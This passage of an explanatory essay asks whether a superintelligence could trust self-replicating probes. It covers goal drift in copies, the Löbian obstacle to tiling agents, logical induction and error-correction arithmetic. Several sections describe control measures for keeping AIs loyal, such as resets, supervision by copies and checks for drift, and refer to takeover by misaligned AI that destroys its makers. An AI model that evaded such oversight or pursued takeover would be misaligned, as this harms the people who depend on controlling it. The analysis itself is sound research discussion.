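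On a single planet, a superintelligence might avoid having separate copies. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the book, in which Sable can think as one mind across hundreds of thousands of chips at once, with a retelling in which it runs as many separate copies. Signal delays between stars would allow only separate copies, and would also rule out Salib's idea of two AIs sharing a single running objective.

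### Does the problem get harder as minds improve?

A superintelligence is much better at alignment than humans, but the minds it has to align may also be much harder to work with. It could probably align a human-level AI in minutes. Aligning another superintelligence might take far longer, and aligning one smarter than itself even longer. Tools for reading minds will improve, but new designs may become harder to read just as quickly. Alignment would then remain a serious problem at every level of ability, and each new design would require new ideas. Small steps wouldn't necessarily solve this, because a long chain of successors can end up very different from the original even if each one differs only slightly from the one before.

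The opposite view is that alignment is largely a one-time problem. The first AI to tackle it might have to work out most of the theory and put its own goals into a form it can pass on. Every later version would then inherit both. Different designs might need different mathematics, but probably not a new theory each time. Nobody knows which view is right, since nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence.

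Finnveden and colleagues mostly avoid the issue. They think that AI of roughly human ability is enough to keep an institution stable, and that an institution with no rivals can refuse to build anything better. If the institution does want better AI, they suggest making each new system only slightly stronger than its testers and having several fast testers check each of the new system's decisions.

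A superintelligence sending out probes could also refuse to build anything smarter than itself, since mining asteroids and assembling spacecraft don't seem to require a more capable mind. But if it froze its designs to keep them loyal, it could lose its probes to a neighbour that had kept improving. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution could hold on to power, but they make an exception for alien civilisations, which might be just as strong, or stronger, at first contact.

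### One goal at two stars

Suppose a superintelligence sends identical probes, A and B, to two stars, each with 100 units of usable matter. Their goal is to make as much of some product X as possible, anywhere. Both probes score every outcome by the same sum,

*U* = *x*<sub>A</sub> + *x*<sub>B</sub>

where *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> are the amounts of X made at each star. At B's star, a unit of matter makes one unit of X. At A's star, conditions are better and it makes 1.5. Shipping matter from B to A wastes a fifth of it, so B's 100 units would arrive as 80 and make 120 units of X instead of 100. B ships everything, including the material of its own body if that can be spared. The total rises from 250 to 270, and both probes prefer that outcome. They don't have to bargain over it.

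Now give both probes the goal "maximise what I control". The code is still identical, but the scores are now

*U*<sub>A</sub> = *c*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> = *c*<sub>B</sub>

where *c* is the amount of matter that each probe controls. B has no reason to ship anything to A. Suppose also that either probe can spend 10 units on an attack that captures the other's 100 units with probability *p*. If B does nothing, A gains 100*p* − 10 units on average by attacking, which is worth doing whenever *p* is more than one in ten. With the first goal, the same attack would be a waste of 10 units, since B would already be putting its matter to the best use.

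Being identical might still prevent a war between them. If A is sure that B will reason exactly as it does, it can expect B to attack whenever it does. Neither would have an advantage, so each could expect to end up with 90 units instead of 100, and both do better by not attacking. But this requires the probes to be alike in their circumstances as well as their code. After a few centuries at different stars, their circumstances will differ, and one may find that it has better weapons.

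If the superintelligence at home also wants to maximise what it controls, a probe with the same goal will try to maximise what the probe controls. Even a perfectly obedient probe wouldn't help much, because the superintelligence would have little control over a star that its orders take a thousand years to reach. Such a superintelligence therefore has less reason to expand.

Finnveden and colleagues see the same difficulty with copies of human brains running on computers. Humans want some things for themselves, so each copy would pursue its own happiness, and the copies could come into conflict. Finnveden and colleagues prefer newly designed minds partly for this reason. A superintelligence could also design a new mind without the selfish goals, but it would then lose the advantage of exact copying.

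Probes that want X anywhere can still disagree about facts. A may think both stars should start making X immediately, while B thinks they should build more factories first. They would need years to compare their evidence. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that distant colonies could carry the same fixed procedure for settling differences in method. That should work as long as the probes still agree on what they want.

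### Learning and reinterpretation

Error correction can ensure that a program runs as written, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that it doesn't prevent changes that come from running the program correctly. A probe has to learn about its new surroundings and adjust its rules of thumb. If its goals are in a separate part of its mind, learning may not change them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so a new experience can shift them. Learning to do its job well could change the goals of an AI with a similar mind.

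Salib argues that faster hardware alone might give an AI new priorities. He imagines a simulated human brain that runs very fast. It would approach problems differently from the person it came from, and would find it hard to deal with a physical world that seemed to have slowed down. A copy running on a small probe might instead have less time to think before it has to act.

A more awkward kind of change, called an ontological crisis, happens when an agent learns that the world isn't made of the things its goal refers to. Finnveden and colleagues, who cite work on it by de Blanc, consider this sort of drift especially difficult to handle. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist built an AI to collect as much caloric as possible, caloric being the invisible fluid that many chemists of the time thought heat was made of. The AI then learns that there is no such fluid, and that heat comes from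 the motion of tiny particles. It could decide that it had wanted heat energy, and gather huge amounts of lukewarm matter. Or it could decide that it had wanted high temperatures, and put all its fuel into making one tiny speck extremely hot. The original goal doesn't determine which, so two identical copies that learned the news in different ways could choose differently and then compete for the same fuel.

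A superintelligence knows much more physics than the chemist did, so it should face fewer such surprises. It could also work out in advance how its goal applies under every theory it considers possible, but this would protect the goal only from discoveries it had anticipated. Vaguer goals are more vulnerable to surprises. "Maximise iron" leaves less to interpret than "maximise the number of happy minds", especially if a probe encounters minds that can merge and split.

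### Keeping learners loyal

Finnveden and colleagues look for ways in which an institution could keep its goals even if the goals of some of its members drift. When a job doesn't require much experience, the institution can frequently reset the AI doing it to a well-tested state. When the job does require experience, less experienced copies can supervise the AI and stop it from doing anything catastrophic. For important decisions, the institution can start a fresh copy of the original mind, explain the situation and ask what to do.

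That last idea seems well suited to a probe, which could carry a sealed copy of the superintelligence and consult it instead of waiting for an answer from home. But a probe that has drifted might not ask, so it would need onboard supervisors with the power to make it ask.

The fresh copy also has to learn about the situation before judging it, and what it learns might change the copy. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest waking several copies and giving them the facts and arguments in different orders. If their answers depend on the order, something may have gone wrong. It is also a warning sign if a less informed copy, after hearing a fair summary, is certain that a better informed one has broken a rule the first copy never wanted broken. If some idea keeps causing trouble, a cautious institution could keep its AIs away from it, or even halt philosophy or technological progress altogether,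 but a probe at an unfamiliar star has less control over what it encounters.

When the goal is complicated, Finnveden and colleagues would verify loyalty by testing whether an AI can predict fairly well what a central interpreter of the goal would say and, separately, whether it wants to act on that. This should be easier than checking that every AI has absorbed the whole goal correctly, and an AI that wasn't sure what the goal required could ask. But asking works only within a reasonable distance, so colonies far apart would need their own interpreters. Finnveden and colleagues think separate interpreters are more likely to acquire slightly different values, perhaps leading to conflict. They still see no obstacle to keeping the same values across many galaxies, provided that each expedition's values are stable to begin with.

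They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to. This assumes that somebody has already solved alignment. In 2022, they said that humanity had no solution, but thought that enough time and effort would probably produce one for the version they needed. That version is relatively easy because the AIs could be of about human ability, wouldn't have to compete with unaligned ones, and could have values close to the intended ones without matching exactly. They didn't discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after a takeover by misaligned AI, which is the situation a superintelligence would be in if it had destroyed its makers. Their work is better evidence that goals can last once they are in place than that they are easy to put there. But an exact copy has the original's goals from the start, so a superintelligence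 with suitable goals may need little more than the evidence that goals can last.

If these methods work, they should work for any superintelligence that discovers them, because they depend on how minds can be built and not on one designer's temperament. It would then be strange if fear of misaligned copies kept nearly all superintelligences from expanding. But nearly all of them could share that fear if the methods don't work.

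### Probes too simple to drift

A superintelligence that didn't trust these methods could send machines that don't learn. The idea came up in a discussion of *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, a post by the LessWrong user Raiden (2016). Raiden suggested that most hostile AIs might be unstable. An AI's goal might contradict itself or change whenever the AI looked at it, or the AI might break down in an ontological crisis. Most such AIs would crash, but some might become powerful first and then destroy both themselves and the civilisation that built them, so we would see no sign of either.

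The commenter Turchin replied that an AI could build self-replicating probes before it failed. If the probes didn't evolve, they would be safe from philosophical crises and would continue consuming the universe after the AI failed. If many AIs had already failed, at least one of them should have built such probes.

Raiden answered that most goals don't call for such probes, because the AI would lead the expansion itself, and that an unstable AI would probably wreck itself with some other destructive technology before it could build a probe. Neither answer helps the deterrence argument much, because that argument is about a superintelligence that is stable enough to plan ahead and is afraid of what it might send. Raiden also argued that any probe able to colonise the universe would need enough intelligence to risk falling into the same trap as its parent, and this answer does apply.

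Turchin found it implausible that 100,000 AIs would all fail before any built a working probe. Raiden thought this could well happen, and added that a probe would also have to get far enough away to escape its maker's destruction.

Raiden gave no estimate of how much intelligence a probe needs. Finding ore, refining it and building working computers without help sounds demanding, but not every probe has to succeed. If a probe with a fixed program launches ten copies and eight fail because they meet something the program doesn't cover, the other two are still enough to double the number of probes in each generation. A superintelligence could also write a very long program, with instructions for every kind of asteroid it can think of. Such a probe would be helpless against an intelligent enemy, but it wouldn't question what its goal meant.

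Turchin also proposed that an AI might build even simpler machines, tiny robots that can copy themselves in space but can't fly to another star. They would drift at random from one comet to the next and spread through the whole galaxy in about a billion years. Turchin thought they might be fairly harmless, like mechanical plants.

Simple machines would be more useful for some goals than for others. A superintelligence that wants paperclips can send out probes with a fixed program to make them at every star they reach. But if it wants something that takes judgement to recognise, such as good music, it has to send a mind that can judge, and trust that mind's taste for as long as the probe keeps working.

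## Mathematical results on trusting a successor

A superintelligence can test a mind before sending it to another star, but it can't run the test for ten thousand years. A proof might cover the whole period, because a theorem about a program applies to every input the program could receive, including untested ones. In the early 2010s, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, asked whether an agent that acts only on proof could approve a successor that reasons as it does. The most natural design can't approve such a successor, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

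### Approving a mind without predicting it

The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not foresee its moves, but they had good reason to believe it would try to win because they knew how it searched possible lines of play. *Vingean reflection*, a page on the Alignment Forum, uses this example to explain Vinge's Principle: an agent that designs another agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the other agent will do. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about other minds, especially minds much like one's own.

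Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed the subject for MIRI in 2015. In their abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they object that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not reflect the principle. They turned instead to agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They thought real agents were unlikely to rely on proof alone, but considered this the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

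Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had developed such a model in 2013. The announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A superintelligence that wants its self-replicating probes to stay loyal would want each generation to pass on its goals in this way.

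### Löb's theorem

A proof system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. The best-known one, ZFC, consists of the standard axioms of set theory and is enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. For a system *T*, write *T* ⊢ φ when *T* proves the statement φ. Write □φ for the statement "*T* proves φ", which *T* can express in its own language. If *T* trusted itself about φ, it would prove □φ → φ, or "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true". That sounds harmless, but Löb's theorem says:

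if *T* ⊢ □φ → φ, then *T* ⊢ φ

As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system therefore can't prove that its own proof of a statement φ would be correct unless it can already prove φ. If φ is "0 = 1", a system *T* that proves "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" must also prove that 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent. This is a version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

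The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence *L*, which states "if *T* proves *L*, then φ". Any system that can handle basic arithmetic can express such a sentence.

1. Assume that *T* proves □φ → φ.
2. If *T* proves *L*, it can also prove that it does, and by *L* that gives φ. *T* can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □*L* → □φ.
3. Combining this with the assumption, *T* proves □*L* → φ.
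4. But □*L* → φ is exactly what *L* says, so *T* has proved *L*.
5. Since *T* has proved *L*, it can prove □*L*. By step 3, it then proves φ.

This problem arises whatever φ is about, and it depends very little on set theory. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that it also affects several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents. These logics become inconsistent once the agents can form sentences about their own reasoning. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

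### A chain of three probes

Suppose every probe takes an action only if it has a proof that the action is safe, and otherwise does nothing. "Safe" might mean that no probe will ever attack the home system as a result. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent of this type with two parts. A clever part, which nobody has to trust, suggests an action along with a proof that the action will do at least as well as a default, such as doing nothing. A simple part checks the proof and takes the default if the proof fails.

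Probe A wants to build probe B, which will later build probe C. A can't list everything B will do, so it tries a general argument:

1. B acts only when its proof system proves that the action is safe. (A can see this in B's code.)
2. Whatever B's proof system proves is true.
3. So whatever B does will be safe.

The superintelligence at home might reason the same way when it decides to trust A. But if B has the same proof system as A, step 2 requires A to prove that any action its own proof system proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, A could then prove that every action is safe, including crashing into the home planet. If A's system is consistent and some actions are dangerous, A can't prove step 2, so it can't use this argument to approve B.

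Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. The simplest way around it is to give B a weaker proof system. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be ZFC. Add axioms saying that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, and call the result *T*<sub>1</sub>. Do the same to *T*<sub>1</sub> to get *T*<sub>2</sub>. Now the chain works for a while:

- A uses *T*<sub>2</sub>. It trusts whatever *T*<sub>1</sub> proves, so it can approve B.
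- B uses *T*<sub>1</sub>. It trusts whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves, so it can approve C.
- C uses *T*<sub>0</sub>. It can't use the argument for another probe like itself, so the chain ends.

A doesn't need to know C's design. B will build C only if *T*<sub>1</sub> proves that doing so is safe, and A already trusts *T*<sub>1</sub>.

Fallenstein and Soares give an example that starts at *T*<sub>7</sub> and allows seven rewrites. They don't find this solution very satisfying, but the countdown limits probes less than it might seem to. C can still do nearly all ordinary mathematics. It could even be cleverer than A, because the cleverness is in the part that suggests actions, and the countdown weakens only the system that checks them. The countdown can also start from a very high number. At 4 light years a hop, a chain of probes needs 25,000 generations to cross the galaxy. If each generation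 lasts 140 years and every probe rewrites itself once a second, the whole chain uses about 110 trillion levels. The first probe's level is then a fifteen-digit number, which takes up almost no memory. Adding one axiom, that a certain very large infinite number exists, is enough to prove that the systems at all these levels are consistent.

The countdown would eventually stop an expansion that was meant to go on forever. A superintelligence that saw endless replication as a risk might even want this limit.

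### Avoiding the countdown

An agent that trusts its successors without a countdown may put its work off forever. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It could press the button now, or leave itself unchanged and decide again a moment later. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that someone will press it eventually. Either way the button gets pressed, so it sees no need to press it now. The later self reasons in the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. A probe whose job is to report home "at some point" could fall into it.

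*A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes trust in oneself and one's successors as necessary but tricky, because the strongest fixes make an agent inconsistent and weaker ones can make it procrastinate. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper already contained two constructions that allow an endless chain of agents. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), each agent in such a chain can justify switching on the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power.

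One construction, called Marcello's Waterfall, leads to the procrastination paradox, while the other, called parametric or model polymorphism, avoids it. In the second construction, the agent has to prove that its plan is safe for κ steps, where κ is a number that it can't put an upper limit on. κ falls by one at every step, so the successor has the same written axioms, but κ stands for a smaller number in them. The drawback is that the agent trusts a copy of itself about only some of its goals.

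Fallenstein later found an endless sequence of proof systems that are all sound, meaning that they prove only true things, and in which every system trusts the next:

*T*<sub>*n*</sub> ⊢ □<sub>*n*+1</sub>φ → φ

where □<sub>*n*+1</sub>φ means that *T*<sub>*n*+1</sub> proves φ. No system in the sequence has to trust itself, and the numbers go up, so they never run out. The price is that this works only when φ says that something holds at every time *t* and a computer could check each *t*. "Up to time *t*, no probe has attacked the home system" fits this form for every *t*, provided that the agent can compute how its environment behaves. "Somebody will eventually press the button" doesn't. A superintelligence worried about deviant probes mostly wants guarantees that certain things will never happen, so the restriction may cost it little. Fallenstein and Soares also show how an agent can compare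 plans by their total payoff over time in this form, if payoffs further in the future count for less.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* also suggests making the problem easier by letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to judge the second one's conclusions. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean protecting the code that acts while letting the machine rewrite the rest. A superintelligence could build a single probe this way, but it couldn't do all the acting itself and leave only the thinking to a probe a thousand light years away.

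### Does an exact copy meet the obstacle?

An agent that insists on proof faces this obstacle even when its successor is an exact copy. The obstacle arises because the successor has the same proof system, so an exact copy is the plainest case. It doesn't depend on the successor being smarter. *Vingean Reflection*, a post about problems left open by a MIRI workshop, says that because of Löb's theorem, a system can't trust calculations made by copies of itself.

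In the post's example, an agent faces a hard decision and sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, choose an action. The agent knows that the copy takes only actions it has proved safe, but can't conclude from this that the action is safe. A commenter thought the agent shouldn't be able to conclude this, because a reliable predictor could then tell the agent that it was about to take some action, and the agent would conclude that the action was safe and take it, whatever it was. The post's author replied with the added condition that the copy must have reached its decision on its own, without imitating anyone.

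An agent can have the same trouble with its own notes. If a probe short of memory saves a theorem without its proof, it will later know that it proved the theorem, but it can't infer that the theorem is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed that the agent should act as if a theorem it has proved is true, without adopting as an axiom that whatever it proves is true. His proposal solves the problem with notes, but not the original obstacle.

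The agent can't prove that its own future self will be safe either. According to *Vingean Reflection*, most logic-based agents with a strict safety rule would therefore choose to destroy themselves. Fallenstein and Soares treat doing nothing as a special case of rewriting oneself into an identical agent. So if a superintelligence refuses to launch an exact copy because it can't prove that the copy's reasoning is sound, it has the same reason to shut itself down.

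That makes the Löbian obstacle a poor explanation for why a superintelligence would stay at home. If it has been running for a thousand years, it can already rely on its own later judgement in some way, whether or not it can prove that judgement sound. An exact copy inherits that ability. There may be other reasons to trust the copy less, such as what it will learn at a different star, but they don't come from Löb's theorem.

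A superintelligence could also have a rule to approve any copy whose code is identical to its own. This wouldn't make its proof system inconsistent, because the rule would govern its actions rather than serve as an axiom. It could bring back the procrastination paradox, since each copy could leave the job to the next, but a deadline would prevent that.

### High confidence instead of proof

Löb's theorem applies to an agent that proves "if my successor proves this, it is true". An agent that gives that statement a 99.9 per cent probability hasn't proved it, so the theorem doesn't apply. Doubt about a shared proof system also doesn't build up over generations. If 25,000 generations of probes all use a system that has a 99.9 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that it is sound for all of them is still 99.9 per cent, because they all depend on the same system. If each generation instead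 carried a separate one-in-a-thousand risk of becoming unsound, the chance that all 25,000 stayed sound would be about one in 70 billion.

Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presented an approach by the researcher Paul Christiano in which a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Fallenstein found that this approach leads to almost the same procrastination paradox as the systems based on proof.

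Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed a different approach in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day as it thinks for longer. Roughly, its probabilities have to be good enough that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount. Suppose it hasn't yet worked out some distant digit of π. Today it gives a 10 per cent chance to the digit being 7, and it knows that by tomorrow it will have done the calculation. It doesn't expect tomorrow's probability to be higher on average than today's, because if it did, it would already have raised today's. It also trusts tomorrow's answer. In simplified form, the self-trust theorem says:

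P<sub>today</sub>(φ | P<sub>later</sub>(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

If the inductor supposes that it will later think φ more than 99 per cent likely, it should now think φ at least about 99 per cent likely on that supposition, with an error that shrinks towards zero as the inductor keeps running. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that the exact version of this property fails, and that the inductor can consult its later beliefs only with limited precision.

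This is much closer to how a superintelligence might trust a probe that knows more than it does. The inductor expects its later beliefs to be better than its present ones, even though it doesn't predict what they will be. But the theorem is only about the inductor's own later beliefs on questions of logic, so it doesn't show that a copy at another star will judge its surroundings correctly or want the right things. The guarantee also takes time to apply, since a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

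*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a reasoner that treats arguments as evidence that later arguments can overturn. Such a reasoner could plausibly trust itself, according to the paper, because Löb's theorem and similar results don't seem to apply. For example, ZFC can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, but it can prove that every finite set of its axioms has a consistency proof in ZFC. An agent that accepts only proof can't conclude from this that ZFC as a whole is consistent, but a reasoner that accepts revisable estimates could take it as good evidence, and change its mind if a contradiction turned up.

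*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) turns from beliefs to decisions. It defines one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. The paper sketches theorems for agents that follow updateless decision theory. Roughly, such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in.

The difficulty is coordination. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button, then loses its memory, learns that this is its second turn, and chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent that decides one situation at a time may press red if it expects its other self to press red. Identical probes at different stars could settle on the worse option in the same way. An agent that chooses its whole plan at once avoids the problem,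 but it has to settle all its future decisions in advance, which Vinge's Principle rules out for a realistic mind.

Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that decides one situation at a time will not strictly prefer to modify itself. The agent needs to know how it will decide later, but not what it will do. The assumptions are strong, however. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one situation and can't force further modifications, so the result is hard to apply to probes that build probes. The agent must also be able to judge how good its best choice will be before it knows what that choice is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows errors in that judgement as long as they shrink on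 average as the agent learns.

Demski and colleagues expect some limits on modification to remain even in better theorems, at least for agents that learn. An agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change in a finite time, so it can't learn from experience whether the change was good. Launching an endless line of probes is one such change. In a description of a research programme on MATS's page *Abram Demski*, Demski says there are still "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

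### Damage and learned goals

Even a correct proof about a probe's program gives little assurance about a damaged probe. If radiation changes one instruction, the theorem is still true of the original program, but the probe is now running a different one. The model of Fallenstein and Soares includes a probability that the agent's behaviour stops following its program, but the agent needs a source other than logic for that probability. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the general point that an agent must assume some probability that its memory is reliable. The agent's proofs about the world are therefore no more reliable than statistical calculations, which need the same assumption.

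These proofs also need a precise statement of the goal. In the model of Fallenstein and Soares, the agent has a definition, in the language of set theory, of the expected utility of every action. A superintelligence that acquired its goals through training may have no such definition. It could define its goal as the score its own neural network gives to an outcome. That definition would be exact, but it would contain a trillion parameters, and the superintelligence might be able to prove hardly anything useful about it. This matters less for an exact copy, which inherits the whole network. For an adapted copy, any mistake in extracting the goal from the network would carry over into every later proof.

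## Calculations and simulations of copying errors

Engineers can estimate how often damage to a probe's program would go undetected, because they have spent decades copying data on unreliable hardware. Their methods apply to any file, including one that contains a mind.

### Keeping a file intact

The simplest method is redundancy, which means keeping several copies of the data and using the majority value for each bit. Suppose each stored bit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping before the next repair. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, at least three must flip, which happens about once in 100 million. Finnveden and colleagues write that the risk falls exponentially with the number of copies.

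Error-correcting codes need less storage than spare copies. For example, 16 bits can be arranged in a square of four rows and four columns, with an extra bit for each row and each column that makes its number of ones even. If one of the 16 bits flips, one row and one column will have an odd number of ones, and the damaged bit is where they cross. This code uses 8 extra bits, whereas two spare copies would use 32. Much better codes exist. By a theorem of information theory, a long enough message needs only a small constant multiple of its own length to make the chance of error as low as anyone likes, and the best codes today come close to the theoretical limit.

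A mind also has to run without errors. One way to ensure this is to split the computation into steps, run each step on several pieces of hardware, and pass the most common output on to the next step. A computation of *w* steps has *w* chances to fail, so each step has to be more reliable when *w* is larger. But the error rate falls exponentially as hardware is added, so the hardware for each step only has to grow in proportion to log *w*. The total computation is then proportional to *w* log *w*, compared with *w* without the protection. A computation of 10<sup>40</sup> steps needs only about twice as much hardware per step as one of 10<sup>20</sup> steps. The process that selects the most common output can also fail, but Finnveden and colleagues note that engineers can design it so that a failure rarely affects many units at once.

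The checksum that Wiley suggested for probes has an easier task, since it only has to detect errors. The probe calculates a short number from the whole file and compares it with the original file's number. A 256-bit number has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, so a randomly corrupted file has about a 1 in 10<sup>77</sup> chance of passing the check. Filling the galaxy takes about 10<sup>11</sup> copyings, one for each star. Even if every copying went wrong, the chance that any bad copy passed would be about 10<sup>−66</sup>. If the probes had to throw away a million bad copies for every good one, the chance would still be about 10<sup>−60</sup>.

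The file must also survive the flight and whatever wait follows. *Keeping Bits Safe*, an article for computing professionals, warns that the danger grows with the amount of data and how long people keep it. Anything with a fixed chance of destruction each century will eventually be destroyed. But *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that copies in different places can have some chance of lasting forever if they fail independently and their number grows with the logarithm of time. Suppose each copy has a one in ten chance of destruction in any century, and lost copies are replaced using surviving ones. Start with one copy and add two more for every tenfold increase in the archive's age. The chance of ever losing all the copies is then less than one in six, and the archive needs only 13 copies after 100 million years.

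All these figures assume that errors are independent, and the 10<sup>−66</sup> covers only random corruption. Independence is a fair assumption for stray radiation that hits single bits. A meteor that destroys a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the copies need to be far apart. Distance doesn't help against a design flaw, because every copy of the original program contains the same flaw. The check numbers still match, and all the machines in a vote give the same wrong answer. Errors caused by sabotage aren't independent either, because an intruder who alters the file may also be able to alter the stored check number or the program that checks the file against it.

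### Comparing probes with cells

Sagan and Newman had likened deviant probes to cancer, and Wiley used the comparison to estimate the risk. A human body goes through about 10<sup>16</sup> cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of copyings needed to fill the galaxy, yet many people never have a malignant tumour. Wiley argues that even if engineers did no better than evolution, the risk of cancer in a galaxy of probes would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk. If that person's lifetime risk is 40 per cent, the galaxy's is one in 250,000.

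Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, object to comparing a probe to a single cell, because a probe probably has many parts that each correspond to a cell, as well as complex software. If a probe had 100,000 such parts, filling the galaxy would require copying parts 10<sup>16</sup> times, and Wiley's whole advantage would be gone. Nicholson and Forgan still agree with Wiley that fear of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes.

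Ordinary computers are better evidence for Wiley's view. Their memory chips constantly leak charge, so they have to rewrite every bit many times a second, yet errors that go undetected and uncorrected are extremely rare. Unlike a dividing cell, a probe can also compare the new copy with a sealed master file before switching it on.

### One lineage and the whole population

Copying might occasionally change a probe's goals for reasons that error correction doesn't cover. Let *p* be the chance of this at each copying. A line of descent that is *L* copyings long stays faithful all the way with probability

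(1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>

while *N* copyings across the whole expansion produce *pN* new deviants on average.

If probes cross the galaxy in hops of 10 light years, the longest lineages have about 10,000 copyings. With a one in a million chance of a changed goal at each copying, about 99 per cent of those lineages keep the original goal. But there are 10<sup>11</sup> copyings altogether, so the goal changes in about 100,000 of them.

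| Chance of a changed goal per copying | Chance that a lineage of 10,000 copyings stays faithful | Expected new deviants in 10<sup>11</sup> copyings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 22,000 | 100 million |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 100 |
| 1 in a trillion | 99.999999% | 0.1 |

The last column counts only the probes in which a change first appears, but those probes also copy themselves. If the average star is 5,000 copyings from home and each copying has a one-in-a-million chance of a change, about half a per cent of all probes, or about 500 million, are new deviants or descend from one. There would be more if deviants spread faster than faithful probes.

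Whether this is acceptable depends on what the superintelligence wants. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, losing half a per cent of the stars hardly matters. If a single deviant could come back and destroy everything it has built, it needs an error rate well below one in 100 billion. Someone who looks at lineages and someone who looks at the population can therefore agree on the numbers but disagree about whether the probes are safe.

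### Launching from home

The superintelligence can reduce the number of generations by sending probes straight to distant stars. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes such a plan. Machines turn Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, which takes about 31 years. The swarm powers fixed launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, so the probes need to carry fuel only for slowing down. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the self-copying part of a probe weighs 30 grams, including its AI, with an upper limit of 500 tonnes. With the 30-gram version, six hours of the swarm's power would be enough to send fusion-powered probes towards every galaxy they could reach at 80 per cent of the speed of light.

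Reaching a more distant target mainly takes longer, so the probes don't need to stop at each star on the way. When a probe arrives in a new galaxy, it builds its own swarm and launches probes to all the stars there at almost the same time. Nearly every star is then within two or three generations of home.

Covering the Milky Way alone would take much less energy. By Armstrong and Sandberg's formulas, sending 100 billion of the 30-gram machines at a tenth of the speed of light, with fusion rockets for braking, would take less than a tenth of a second of the swarm's power. Sending the same number of 500-tonne machines would take about two weeks of its power. Spare probes to replace those lost to collisions would add to these figures.

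With three generations and a one in a million chance of a changed goal at each copying, 99.9997 per cent of lineages keep the original goal. Copying errors still change the goals of about 100,000 probes, because the superintelligence still needs a probe for every star, but most of these errors occur in the last generation and aren't passed on. The total number of probes with changed goals, including those that inherit an error, falls from about 500 million to at most 300,000. If the superintelligence builds every probe at home, it can also inspect each one before launch, which it can't do for a probe built a thousand light years away.

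A direct flight across the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light takes a million years, so the probe's memory has to survive much longer between repairs with fresh material. When it arrives, it still has to build local machinery, and it may change as it learns. But Armstrong and Sandberg agree that fewer generations give colonies less opportunity to evolve away from the original culture. They think this makes it more plausible that a single civilisation could keep the same motives everywhere.

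### Errors in the workshop

A probe can build a faulty copy even if its computer files contain no errors. Kowald (2015), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that small manufacturing errors could build up until the probes can no longer reproduce. The machines that cut, weld and weigh the parts have limited accuracy. If they make slightly less accurate machines, those will make even less accurate ones.

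The idea comes from biology. Ribosomes, the structures that make proteins in a cell, consist partly of proteins, so they make parts for new ribosomes. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers worked out what happens when ribosomes make mistakes. If their accuracy is below a critical level, each generation is less accurate than the one before, until the cell can no longer make proteins, which is called an error catastrophe. Above that level, the error rate becomes stable, and healthy cells are normally in this range.

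Kowald illustrates the catastrophe with a toy model. The condition of a probe after *n* generations is

*S*(*n*) = *q*<sup>*n*</sup>

where *q* is a quality factor below 1. The time it takes to build the next probe is

*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*<sub>d</sub>)

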